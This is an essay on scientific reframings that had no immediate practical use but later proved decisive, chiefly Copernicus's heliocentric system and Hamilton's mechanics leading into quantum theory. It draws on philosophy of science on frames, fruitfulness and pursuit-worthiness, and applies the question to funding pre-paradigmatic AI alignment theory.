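# Scientific reframings that enabled nothing at first and proved decisive later

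## What a reframing is, and what it means for one to enable nothing

In 1834 and 1835 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton rewrote Newtonian mechanics in a form that gave the same predictions as Newton's. About ninety years later, the founders of quantum mechanics built their theory on Hamilton's form.

The history of science has other episodes like this. Somebody proposes a new way of describing a subject, and for decades nobody can use it to build or predict anything new. Then a new problem, instrument or neighbouring theory appears, and the description becomes indispensable. Able people also spent years on other descriptions that looked just as good to them at the time but never proved useful.

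The comparison matters to funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much alignment theory has no application yet. A funder could pay only for theory that already lets someone do something, or could pay for theory that removes confusion and wait for applications. Supporters of either rule can find historical examples that suit them, especially if words like "useful" and "fruitful" are loosely defined.

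### Frames

In this report, a frame is a set of concepts that determines which questions people can ask about a subject and what counts as an answer. A reframing replaces one frame with another, with or without adding new facts or predictions.

The word comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Camp (2020), in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, applies it to any slogan, diagram, metaphor or model that someone uses as an "open-ended principle for understanding a target subject". Whoever adopts a frame takes on a taxonomy, a way of dividing the subject into kinds. Some features then become prominent, meaning quick to notice and recall. Some become central, meaning that they explain many of the others. (Camp's test for centrality is to ask how much of your thinking about the subject would change if you stopped believing in that one feature.)

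Camp's example from anthropology, which she takes from Helen Longino and Ruth Doell, shows how far two frames can differ over the same facts. Both sides in a dispute about early tool use agree that men hunted and women gathered, and both use tools to explain the growth of flexible intelligence. One side starts from hunting and stone tools, while the other starts from the nutritional strain of pregnancy and nursing, and from the sticks and reeds that women used for digging and carrying. They end up with different chronologies and causal histories. Either side can dismiss a find that doesn't fit as an anomaly, so no single find is likely to settle such a dispute.

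A frame also takes practice. Camp notes that Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use to keep track of particle interactions, are hard work for beginners, although their whole advantage to fluent users is ease. The first people to take up a frame therefore have to practice it before they benefit from it.

The philosopher Chris Haufe borrowed Camp's term for his book *Fruitfulness* (2024) and used it more narrowly. Schindler and Duerr (2025), in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, describe his frames as sets of ordering principles that let researchers state problems they can work on. A mathematical structure can serve as a frame, and so can an informal analogy, such as James Clerk Maxwell's comparison of electrical phenomena with fluid flow.

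### Fruitfulness

Haufe asks why a scientist would leave an old theory with a long record of solved problems for a new one that has none. He calls this the puzzle of promise. He answers that the scientists who switch see a set-up that makes a whole family of problems look solvable. His example is Newton's treatment of planetary motion, where the pattern of argument used for elliptical orbits also works for orbits in the shape of any other conic section. On this view, fruitfulness is "the unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems".

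Because that definition includes the word "unexpected", people can only guess, when a frame first appears, whether it will be fruitful. They can call it fruitful only in hindsight, once it has produced solvable problems and results beyond those it was made for. A dead end is a frame that people seriously worked on and then abandoned without getting the results they expected from it. A frame can be both fruitful and a dead end, for example if mathematicians get years of good problems from an idea that never produces the physics its inventors wanted.

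Schindler and Duerr point out that Haufe says little about what makes a problem solvable and leaves truth and fit with observation out of his account. Without such a check, a closed circle of researchers could set each other problems, solve them to the group's satisfaction and count as fruitful. Kuehn (2026) offers a repair in the review *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness*, arguing that scientists want solvable problems because they want solutions, so choosing a fruitful frame means aiming for the most solutions eventually and accepting fewer now. This reading keeps what is useful in Haufe's account and is safer for judging historical cases.

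Schindler and Duerr also object to Haufe's insistence that problems already solved don't help with the puzzle of promise. If he means that they give no reason at all to expect more successes, he is surely wrong, because even small early results are some evidence about a frame's later ones.

### Practical and research affordances

Saying that a frame enabled nothing can mean either that it had no practical affordance or that it had no research affordance. A frame has a practical affordance if it lets people outside the theory predict, build, cure or control something, and a research affordance if it lets researchers define, derive, calculate or prove something.

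Classical mechanics shows how a frame can offer the second without the first. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's eighteenth-century formulation describes a system by its positions and velocities, while Hamilton's uses momenta instead of velocities. Hunt (2020) compares them in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*. For a system with *n* independent coordinates, Lagrange's method yields *n* second-order differential equations and Hamilton's yields 2*n* first-order ones. Both require 2*n* starting values, and for a well-behaved class of systems, anyone can translate one into the other without losing physical information.

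The difference appears when the system has a symmetry. Take a planet of mass $m$ at distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ from a sun of mass $M$. Its Lagrangian, the function from which the equations of motion follow, is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m(\dot r^2 + r^2\dot\theta^2) + \frac{GMm}{r}.$$

The angle $\theta$ itself does not occur, only its rate of change, because the sun pulls equally hard in every direction. It follows that the angular momentum $p_\theta = mr^2\dot\theta$ keeps a constant value, call it $\alpha$. The angular velocity $\dot\theta$ is not constant, since the planet swings round faster when it is close to the sun, and so it stays in the Lagrangian as a variable. The Hamiltonian contains the momentum instead:

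$$H = \frac{p_r^2}{2m} + \frac{p_\theta^2}{2mr^2} - \frac{GMm}{r}.$$

Write $\alpha$ for $p_\theta$, and only $r$ and its momentum $p_r$ are left. A problem about motion in a plane has become a problem about motion along a line. (Making the same substitution directly in the Lagrangian gives a wrong equation, with the sign of one term reversed.)

Switching from one form to the other does not change where an astronomer predicts the planet will be, but it gives a mathematician one fewer variable to deal with and a method that works on every system with this kind of symmetry.

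Philosophers disagree about what the mathematician has gained. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happens is knowing its explanation in a scientific way, which would mean that two formulations containing the same explanation should give the same understanding. Hunt replies that a person can understand a system's motion in Lagrange's terms and not in Hamilton's, and that showing the two are equivalent takes insight. The historical question can be answered without settling this dispute, because researchers could act on the gain whatever it is called.

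In most of the cases worth studying, "enabled nothing" means that the reframing had no practical use. If it had been no use in research either, people would have had very little reason to keep working on it.

### Why a restatement can matter

Saying the same thing differently can help because people work out the consequences of what they know a few at a time, and the effort depends heavily on how they have written the problem down. It would not help a reasoner who saw every consequence instantly. Data already in hand also often support conclusions that nobody has drawn yet. A good reformulation makes some of these consequences easier to reach.

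Hunt, in *Symmetry and Reformulation*, includes Arabic and Roman numerals among the examples. Both notations name the same numbers, but multiplying XLVII by XXIX is harder than multiplying 47 by 29. A more important example is Lagrange's gravitational potential, a single function whose derivatives give the forces on all the bodies in a system. It began as a way to save labour, but physics is now hard to imagine without potentials.

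This argument shows that a restatement can be valuable, but most restatements may still be trivial changes of notation. It also suggests one reason people underrate the valuable ones. Students learn Newton's ideas in the tidy form his successors gave them, and credit the tidiness to Newton.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

It is usually more useful to ask whether these frames were worth pursuing when they were new than whether anyone should have believed them. The philosopher Larry Laudan separated accepting a theory from pursuing it in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), and *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops the distinction. Accepting a theory means treating it as true on the strength of the evidence, while pursuing it means spending effort on it. Duerr and Fischer quote Peter Achinstein's list of what pursuit includes: making the idea precise, relating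 it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Achinstein does not include believing that the idea is true, or even probable. Researchers also pursue models they know to be false, such as Thomas Schelling's simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated.

An idea is pursuit-worthy if it deserves further work. An analogy may be a good reason to pursue a theory even though it is a poor reason to believe it, and two incompatible theories can both be worth pursuing. Duerr and Fischer argue that the standards for pursuit are not simply lower than those for belief, because a promising idea must also offer something that evidence alone would not supply, such as simplicity or unifying power. There is no agreed formula for pursuit-worthiness. Laudan suggested backing whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest, and von Eckardt (1990)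 raised several objections to this in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*.

If a reframing leaves every prediction unchanged, no observation can favour the new frame over the old one, so the only decision is whether to work with it.

### Paradigms, and fields without one

How a new frame fares also depends on the field that receives it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Opticks* was one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he also used the word more broadly, for everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments and values. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a model solution that gives researchers new puzzles,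 ways to attack them and a standard for judging the answers. A paradigm therefore requires a solved problem worth copying and a community that agrees to copy it, while a frame can exist for decades without either.

A field is pre-paradigmatic while its researchers do not yet share concepts, methods and standards for a good result. Kuhn's best example is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of the subject as there were important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally fundamental. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Because researchers did not agree on what mattered, they failed to record things that later seemed obvious. For example, hardly any of the early surveys mention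 that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it.

Researchers who thought electricity was a fluid could hardly explain the known attractions and repulsions. But a fluid might be bottled, so several of them tried to bottle electricity. This led in the mid-1740s to the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar then became the best argument for his own theory, which gave the field its first paradigm. The fluid frame thus led to a working device almost at once, even though it fitted the known facts badly and researchers agreed on very little. Some new frames are useful early, and confusion in a field doesn't excuse a frame that never becomes useful.

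Researchers often describe AI alignment as pre-paradigmatic because they have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, as explained in *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note from Dovetail, a group working on agent foundations (mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and reasoning are). Even the word "alignment" has several meanings that hide disagreements about aims, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists what counts as evidence and how to measure progress among the field's foundational questions.

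### Four questions for every case

1. What did the people who proposed the frame say about their subject?
2. What could anyone do with it in the first decades? Practical and research affordances need separate answers.
3. What had to arrive before it mattered? It might be an instrument, a piece of mathematics or another theory.
4. Would the later success have come without it? This is the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun history. Haufe discusses what he calls "close shaves", discoveries that might never have happened had things gone slightly differently. He argues that a community which pursues fruitful ideas will make progress whichever discoveries happen to turn up. That may be a good defence of pursuing such ideas in general, but it cannot show that a particular frame deserves the credit for a particular result. If others would have reached the same result by another road five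 years later, the frame was worth five years.

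## Same predictions, different structure: Copernicus and Hamilton

Nicolaus Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543) described the Earth as circling the Sun instead of sitting at the centre of the planetary system. Astronomers who used it predicted planetary positions little better than before, and few of them believed that the Earth moved. Hamilton's papers of 1834 and 1835 changed no predictions. Later physicists needed both, because Copernicus's arrangement determined the relative distances of the planets, which the older astronomy had not fixed, and because they could alter the form of Hamilton's equations to get a new theory.

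### How accurate Copernicus was

In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy's *Almagest* set out a method for calculating where each planet would appear in the sky. In his model, a planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle, the deferent, which encloses a motionless Earth. Copernicus put the Earth among the planets but still built every motion out of circles, so he needed small corrective circles too.

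The historian Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, used a computer to work out where the planets really were in the sixteenth century. He then checked two almanac makers of the time, Johannes Stoeffler, who used Ptolemaic tables, and Johannes Stadius, who used Copernicus's numbers. Their errors were about the same size. For Mars they could reach roughly five degrees under either system, which is ten times the apparent width of the full Moon. Nor did Copernicus save on circles. For motion along the zodiac he needed 18, and Ptolemy had needed 15. (The story that medieval astronomers had piled up eighty circles is a myth. Gingerich recomputed the standard medieval tables and found Ptolemy's plain model underneath, with one epicycle per outer planet.)

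*Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, an essay in the science review *Inference*, disputes this verdict. It uses the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the century, who on 301 occasions compared an observed longitude (a position along the zodiac) with the predictions of both systems.

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
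| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| All | 301 | 122 | 172 |

The remaining comparisons are ties. Copernicus did much better for the three outer planets. For latitude, a planet's distance above or below the Sun's path, Ptolemy was closer in 118 of 198 comparisons. *Inference* concludes that astronomers had a good, purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory.

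The numbers show that "no better than Ptolemy" is too strong, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The comparisons are clustered, with 31 of the 59 for Mars falling in two years, so they are far from independent. In one of those years, 1593, both systems failed badly. On 22 August the Ptolemaic prediction for Mars was five degrees too far along the zodiac and the Copernican one was four and a half degrees short. According to Gingerich, this failure recurred for a few weeks every 32 years and had apparently gone unnoticed for centuries.

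A moving Earth cannot by itself improve a predicted position. In a drawing of the Sun, the Earth and Mars, the direction from the Earth to Mars is the same whichever of the three is held fixed. Copernicus's advantage for the outer planets must therefore have come from the particular numbers and circles he used. Tycho saw the advantage but kept the Earth still in his own system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

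A moving Earth did imply that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year. Nobody measured this shift until 1838, so for three centuries Copernicans had to explain its apparent absence by saying that the stars were enormously far away.

### Who believed it before 1600

The historian Robert Westman identified ten people before 1600 who held that the Earth really goes round the Sun. Four came from German-speaking lands: Georg Joachim Rheticus, Christopher Rothmann, Johannes Kepler and Michael Maestlin. Galileo Galilei and Giordano Bruno were Italian, and Thomas Harriot and Thomas Digges were English. The other two were Simon Stevin, from Bruges, and the Spanish friar Diego de Zúñiga. In *Copernicus' First Friends*, Tredwell and Barker (2004) adopt Westman's list and add the physician and geographer Gemma Frisius, and William Gilbert as a probable case. They warn that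 Rothmann seems to have changed his mind around 1590, and that a few others may be missing from the list.

Many more people used Copernicus's mathematics. Erasmus Reinhold, a professor at Wittenberg, based his *Prutenic Tables* (1551) on Copernicus's models but showed no interest in a moving Earth. The University of Cambridge's *Copernicus and Astronomical Tables* describes Reinhold's tables as a conservative replacement, laid out so that almanac makers could follow the same steps as before for the same astrological purposes. In practice, Copernicus's book gave people a new version of a tool they already had.

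The believers were mostly impressed by what Copernicus's system explained. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn periodically seem to stop and move backwards, always when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy had to build that timing into his models. If the Earth is a planet, the timing follows, because an outer planet appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, which happens when the Earth passes between it and the Sun. Gemma and Rothmann both argued that Copernicus explained what Ptolemy had only described. Maestlin had another reason, the comet of 1577. He calculated that it would have crashed through Ptolemy's planetary spheres but fitted into the gap between Venus and the Earth in Copernicus's system.

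Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that astronomers of the time agreed fairly well about the merits and faults of Copernicus's theory but differed about what to do next. Many admired Copernicus for removing the equant, an off-centre point that Ptolemy had used to regulate a planet's speed. Some of them, including Tycho, tried to build an Earth-centred system without it. Almost everyone saw that a moving Earth contradicted Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe. Most took this as an objection to the theory, but a few, including Galileo, took it as a reason to look for a new physics.

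Lichtenstein treats the choice as a question of which theory was worth pursuing. That must be right for Copernicus himself, because when he started there was no finished Sun-centred theory to compare with Ptolemy's. It fits Gemma and Rothmann less well, because they praised the theory for something it already explained rather than for what it might later achieve.

### The distance of Venus

Venus never strays far from the Sun in the sky. Its greatest angle from the Sun is about 46 degrees. In Copernicus's system this one angle gives the size of Venus's orbit, and University of Sheffield's *planetary distances* sets out the geometry. When the angle is greatest, the line of sight from the Earth just touches Venus's orbit, so it meets the line from the Sun to Venus at a right angle. The Sun, Venus and the Earth then form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the distance from the Earth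 to the Sun, and

$$\frac{\text{Sun to Venus}}{\text{Sun to Earth}} = \sin 46^\circ \approx 0.72.$$

Ptolemy had the same number, since he gave Venus an epicycle with a radius of a little over 43 units on a deferent of 60, a ratio of about 0.72. But for him this ratio related only Venus's own two circles. Doubling the size of both circles would leave a planet's path in the sky unchanged, as *Ptolemy's cosmos, to scale* explains for Saturn. Each planet therefore had its own scale, and no observation of its position connected that scale with any other planet's.

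Copernicus changed what the circles meant. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 11* (2025) points out that in Ptolemy's model of Venus, the deferent represents the Sun's orbit and the epicycle represents Venus's orbit around the Sun. For an outer planet the roles are swapped, and the epicycle represents the Earth's orbit. Mars has an epicycle of 39.5 units on a deferent of 60, so its distance from the Sun is 60/39.5, or about 1.52 times the Earth's. The Earth's orbit appears in every planet's model, which puts all their distances on a common scale. Astronomers had had the data for these distances for fourteen centuries but no reason to interpret them that way.

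Ptolemy did estimate the planets' distances. As the historian Carman explains, the *Almagest* fixes only the proportions within each planet's model, but Ptolemy tried to find the absolute distances in a later work, the *Planetary Hypotheses*. To do this, he had to assume that the planets' spheres fit inside one another with no gaps. Copernicus needed no such assumption once he had put the Sun in the middle. In his preface, he compared his predecessors' work to a monster made of well-drawn limbs from different bodies. Gingerich thinks the theory's real simplification is that it fixes the relative sizes of the planets' orbits.

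### What Kepler and Newton needed from it

The first big project to use the new distances was Kepler's *Mystery of the Cosmos* (1596), which tried to explain the spacing of the six planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. Maestlin, Kepler's former teacher, added an appendix with the Copernican distances. The explanation was wrong, but Kepler was asking why the orbits have the sizes they do, which astronomers could hardly ask within Ptolemy's system.

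Kepler did better with Mars, which returns to the same point of its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different point of its own. He could therefore take two sightings 687 days apart and locate Mars where the lines crossed. Stevin, in the *Mathematical Memoirs* that Tredwell and Barker discuss, describes the same idea of using the distance between two positions of the Earth as the base of a triangle. Triangulation with Tycho's observations led Kepler to the elliptical orbit he published in *New Astronomy* in 1609.

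The geometry did not require a moving Earth. Kepler worked out the early calculations of that book in Ptolemy's, Copernicus's and Tycho's systems to show that all three gave the same results. He preferred Copernicus's system for a physical reason. In it the outer planets move more slowly than the inner ones, which suggested to him that something in the Sun drives the planets and weakens with distance.

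In 1618 Kepler found the exact relation, and he published it the following year. The square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If the Earth's year and distance are both set to 1, Venus has a distance of 0.72, whose cube is 0.373, and a year of 0.615, whose square is 0.378. For Mars, the cube is 3.51 and the square is 3.53. Nobody could have noticed this pattern while each planet's distance was free to take any value.

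Newton's inverse-square law then follows easily, at least for circular orbits. A planet circling at distance $r$ with period $T$ accelerates towards the Sun at $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. If $T^2$ is proportional to $r^3$, the acceleration is proportional to $r/r^3$, or $1/r^2$. In the *Principia* (1687), Newton carefully worded Kepler's relation so that it held whether the Earth went round the Sun or the Sun round the Earth. He took from Copernicus, by way of Kepler, a set of planets circling the Sun at known relative distances, and he derived the Earth's motion instead of assuming it.

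Astronomers also needed the telescope to test Ptolemy's system against Copernicus's. In Ptolemy's usual arrangement, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look more than a crescent. In 1610 Galileo saw it go through a full set of phases, as it must if it circles the Sun. This refuted Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's, in which Venus also circles the Sun.

Without Copernicus, Kepler and Newton might not have made their discoveries. Someone else could have thought of a Sun-centred system later, since it required no new observations, and Gingerich sees no astronomical reason why someone could not have defended one centuries earlier. But the reinterpretation had been available since Ptolemy, and no one is known to have worked it out in comparable detail in the 1,400 years before Copernicus, so it is hard to argue that it was bound to come soon. Tycho's system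 would have supplied the same distances, but he built it by adapting Copernicus's.

### One spring in three forms

With Hamilton the equality of predictions is exact. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, displaced by a distance $x$ from its resting place. A dot stands for a rate of change. Newton's form starts from the force:

$$m\ddot{x} = -kx.$$

Lagrange's form starts from a single function, the energy of motion minus the stored energy, and applies a fixed rule to it:

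$$L = \tfrac12 m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac12 kx^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{x}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

The left side of the rule is $m\ddot{x}$ and the right side is $-kx$, so this is Newton's equation again. Hamilton's form uses the total energy, written in terms of position and momentum $p$, and has two rules:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kx^2, \qquad \dot{x} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot{p} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = -kx.$$

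Since $p = m\dot{x}$, the equation for $\dot{p}$ is again $m\ddot{x} = -kx$. Suppose the mass is 1 kilogram, the stiffness is 4 newtons per metre, and someone pulls the mass out 10 centimetres and lets go. All three forms give $x = 0.10\cos 2t$, which repeats every 3.14 seconds.

Popular accounts, including some by alignment researchers who cite the case, credit Lagrange with the principle that a system moves so as to make its "action" as small as possible. The action they mean is the total of $L$ over time,

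$$S = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} L \, dt,$$

and the principle is Hamilton's. It appeared in 1834 and 1835, two decades after Lagrange's death. It compares all the paths a system might take between two given configurations at two given times, and picks out the path for which a small change in the route makes no first-order difference to $S$. (The action is therefore stationary. It need not be a minimum.) Lagrange did know an older principle of least action, due to Pierre Louis Maupertuis and Leonhard Euler, which concerns a different quantity and compares paths of equal energy. In the *Mécanique analytique* (1788) he based his mechanics on the balance of forces and treated the older principle as a consequence.

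### What the new forms were good for in the nineteenth century

Lagrange's method made it easier to analyse a linkage or a pendulum hung from another pendulum. It lets you describe the system by whichever angles or lengths are convenient and ignore the forces in the rods and joints that only hold it together. Butterfield (2004), in *Between Laws and Models*, stresses that such schemes widen the range of problems people can solve and often yield solid information about a system even when nobody can solve its equations. The usual example is a conserved quantity.

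Few, if any, nineteenth-century machines seem to have depended on Hamilton's form. Its basic version applies to forces that come from a stored energy, so it does not readily account for friction, which engineers can seldom ignore. It was more useful to mathematicians and astronomers. Carl Jacobi, who improved Hamilton's method soon after it appeared, used it to find the shortest paths on the surface of an ellipsoid. The astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about twenty years on the motion of the Moon, using changes of variable that preserve the form of Hamilton's equations. In 1902 Josiah Willard Gibbs founded his statistical mechanics on the same equations, because a set of possible states keeps the same volume over time when its coordinates are positions and momenta.

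Engineering uses came in the twentieth century. Baumgarten (2021), in *The Vertical Logic of Hamiltonian Methods (Part 1)*, gives one from the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles round a widening spiral by means of an alternating voltage. On each turn $n$, a particle gains energy according to its timing relative to the voltage, the phase $\phi$:

$$\frac{dE}{dn} = E_G\cos\phi,$$

where $E_G$ is the largest possible gain. Energy and phase are a pair in the same sense as position and momentum, so a function playing the part of $H$ must exist, and the equation above shows that it is $E_G\sin\phi$ in a machine tuned to keep its particles in step. Hamilton's other rule then gives

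$$\frac{d\phi}{dn} = -\frac{\partial E_G}{\partial E}\sin\phi.$$

If the available voltage varies with the radius of the orbit, and therefore with the particle's energy, the particle drifts out of step. Physicists usually calculate this drift with Maxwell's equations, from the magnetic field that the uneven voltage creates. By then, they had long since learned Hamilton's methods for other reasons.

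### From Poisson brackets to Dirac's commutators

The first link between quantum theory and Hamilton's mechanics was an area. On a plot of the spring's momentum against its position, each swing traces an ellipse whose area is the energy divided by the frequency, $E/\nu$. In 1900 Max Planck found that he could explain the colours of hot bodies if an oscillator's energy came in multiples of $h\nu$, where $h$ is a new constant of nature. The area of the ellipse is then a whole number times $h$. During the 1910s Arnold Sommerfeld and others extended the rule to electrons in atoms. They required the corresponding area for each position coordinate $q$, $\oint p\,dq$, to be a multiple of $h$, and borrowed techniques that astronomers had developed for planetary orbits.

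These rules worked for hydrogen but failed for many other atoms. In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg tried something more drastic, replacing the position of an electron with an array of numbers, one for each possible jump between two energy levels. The product of two such arrays can depend on the order in which they are multiplied, so $qp$ is no longer equal to $pq$. Heisenberg found this awkward, but Paul Dirac, a research student at Cambridge, came to think it was the most important feature of the theory.

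By Dirac's later account, he was out for a walk one Sunday in October when it occurred to him that $qp - pq$ resembled something in advanced mechanics called a Poisson bracket. He couldn't remember exactly what that was, and had to wait until Monday for a library to open. Siméon Denis Poisson had introduced the bracket in 1809 for calculations about planetary orbits:

$$\{f,g\} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial q}\frac{\partial g}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\frac{\partial g}{\partial q}.$$

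The bracket of position and momentum is $\{q,p\} = 1$. In Hamilton's mechanics, the bracket also gives the rate of change of any quantity $f$ that doesn't depend explicitly on time: $\dot{f} = \{f,H\}$.

Dirac first matched the two expressions for very large orbits, where quantum and classical results ought to agree. His textbook *The Principles of Quantum Mechanics* has a neater argument. Assume that quantum quantities have a bracket that obeys the classical rules, including the product rule

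$$\{ab,c\} = a\{b,c\} + \{a,c\}b,$$

but keep every factor in its original order. Now work out $\{ab,cd\}$ twice, once by splitting up $ab$ first and once by splitting up $cd$ first. Classically the two answers agree automatically. If order matters, they agree only if

$$\{a,c\}(bd - db) = (ac - ca)\{b,d\}.$$

The pair $a,c$ has nothing to do with the pair $b,d$, so the difference $ac - ca$ must be the same constant times the bracket for every pair. Dirac wrote the constant as $i\hbar$, where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$ and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Hence

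$$ac - ca = i\hbar\{a,c\}, \qquad qp - pq = i\hbar.$$

The difference on the left is called a commutator. With this rule a physicist can get a quantum theory of a classical system by writing down its $H$ and replacing brackets with commutators. For the spring, $qH - Hq$ comes to $i\hbar p/m$, which gives $\dot{q} = p/m$. The equations of motion look the same as in Hamilton's version, but because of the commutator the spring can now have only certain energies.

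In 1946 Hilbrand Groenewold showed the recipe's limits by proving that no rule can match brackets to commutators for every polynomial in $q$ and $p$ at once. Classical mechanics suggested the right quantum theory in the important cases without fully determining it.

### From the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to Schrödinger's

Erwin Schrödinger used another part of the same inheritance. Hamilton had come to mechanics from optics, where he had found that a single function could describe a whole family of light rays. He carried the idea over to moving bodies, and Jacobi turned it into a general method. For a particle of energy $E$ moving along a line, with stored energy $V(x)$, the method asks for a function $W(x)$ whose slope at each point is the particle's momentum. The energy equation becomes

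$$\frac{1}{2m}\left(\frac{dW}{dx}\right)^2 + V(x) = E.$$

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the particle. In his first paper on wave mechanics, in January 1926, Schrödinger replaced $W$ with a new function $\psi$ by setting $W = K\log\psi$, where $K$ is a constant. After multiplying through by $\psi^2$, he had

$$\frac{K^2}{2m}\left(\frac{d\psi}{dx}\right)^2 + (V - E)\psi^2 = 0.$$

Classical mechanics requires the left side to be zero everywhere. Schrödinger dropped that requirement. He asked instead that the left side, added up over all space, should be stationary when $\psi$ changes slightly, which is the kind of condition Hamilton had put on the action. The standard method for such problems then gives

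$$-\frac{K^2}{2m}\frac{d^2\psi}{dx^2} + V\psi = E\psi.$$

With $K = \hbar$, this is Schrödinger's equation. In three dimensions, with $V$ set to the electrical attraction of a proton, it gives the energy levels of hydrogen.

The step in the middle looks arbitrary. Schrödinger admitted as much in his second paper, a few weeks later, and gave a better motive. Light travels along rays only approximately, when its wavelength is small compared with the objects in its path. Hamilton had shown that particles in mechanics follow the same mathematics as rays in optics, so Schrödinger suggested that particle paths might be an approximation too, and that mechanics was missing the waves behind them. The mathematics supports this reading, because if you put $\psi = e^{iW/\hbar}$ into Schrödinger's equation and drop the term that still contains $\hbar$, you get the Hamilton-Jacobi equation back.

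Hamilton could not have taken this step in 1834, although he eventually had most of the mathematics. According to Baumgarten, he was the first to publish the formula for the speed of a group of waves, $d\omega/dk$, where $\omega$ measures frequency in time and $k$ measures how tightly the waves are packed in space. The speed of a particle in Hamilton's equations is $\partial H/\partial p$. Baumgarten shows that if you represent a particle by a group of waves, setting the two speeds equal makes frequency proportional to energy and $k$ proportional to momentum, which leads almost directly to Schrödinger's equation. But in the 1830s no experiment suggested that a moving particle has a frequency, and nobody could have calculated that frequency from the particle's energy without Planck's constant.

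### Equivalent theories and guessing

In *The Character of Physical Law* (1965), Richard Feynman imagines two theories that rest on different ideas but have exactly the same consequences, so no experiment can distinguish them. But a physicist who suspects that the known laws are incomplete has to guess what to change, and a small, natural change to one theory may be a complicated and unlikely-looking change to the other. Feynman therefore recommends that theorists learn several forms of the same physics.

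Feynman had personal reasons to think so. As a student he had worked with John Wheeler on a version of electrodynamics in which charges act on one another after a delay. The theory had an action but no ordinary Hamiltonian, so Dirac's recipe did not apply. A visitor to Princeton told him about a 1933 paper in which Dirac had looked for the role of the Lagrangian in quantum theory. Feynman built on it to develop a third form of quantum mechanics, which adds up a contribution $e^{iS/\hbar}$ for every path a particle might take. He had wanted it for the delayed theory, which did not work out, but particle physicists now use the sum over paths routinely.

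Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether the two formulations in such cases are one theory or two. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall 2018) reviews their answers, using Lagrange's mechanics as an opening example. Some philosophers in the first two thirds of the twentieth century held that two theories are the same if they make all the same predictions. A standard objection is that David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics arguably makes the same predictions as the usual version, yet seems to be a different account of the world because it gives every particle a definite position at all times.

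Clark Glymour proposed a stricter test of equivalence in the 1970s. Each theory is extended with definitions of the other's terms, using only its own vocabulary. The theories are equivalent if the two extended versions have exactly the same theorems. Weatherall also notes that philosophers easily assume every theory has rivals with identical predictions, although there is no known method for producing rivals that are more than trivial changes of notation.

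All these tests compare the contents of finished theories. Two formulations could pass the strictest of them and still differ in the way Feynman cared about, so proving that a reframing is equivalent to the old theory doesn't show that it is worthless. But Feynman's point is limited, because it gives no way to tell in advance which formulation will suggest the right guess. A physicist can also learn a second form of mechanics in a few months, a much smaller commitment than years of work on a frame that nobody has yet developed.

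### Quantum mechanics without Hamilton

There is good evidence that physicists could have found quantum mechanics another way. Heisenberg's paper of July 1925 starts from an equation of motion in Newton's form. Working from that paper, Max Born and Pascual Jordan reached the rule for $qp - pq$ by September, before Dirac and without Poisson brackets. Schrödinger's equation can also be derived more directly. In 1923 and 1924 Louis de Broglie had proposed that a particle of momentum $p$ has a wavelength $h/p$. Substituting this wavelength into the ordinary equation for a steady wave, and using $p^2 = 2m(E - V)$ from the conservation of energy, gives Schrödinger's equation in two lines. Schrödinger's notebooks suggest that he first reached it in roughly this way and found the derivation from Hamilton and Jacobi afterwards.

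But each of these routes used some of the older formalism. Heisenberg took his quantum condition from Sommerfeld's rule about $\oint p\,dq$, which is an area in Hamilton's plane. Born and Jordan used Hamilton's equations to prove that the commutator stays constant in time. De Broglie argued for matter waves by comparing the principle of least action with the corresponding principle for light.

Even if Hamilton's equations were indispensable, someone else might have found them. Lagrange and Poisson had already written equations of nearly the same form around 1809 to describe slow changes in planetary orbits, and Jacobi was capable of generalising them.

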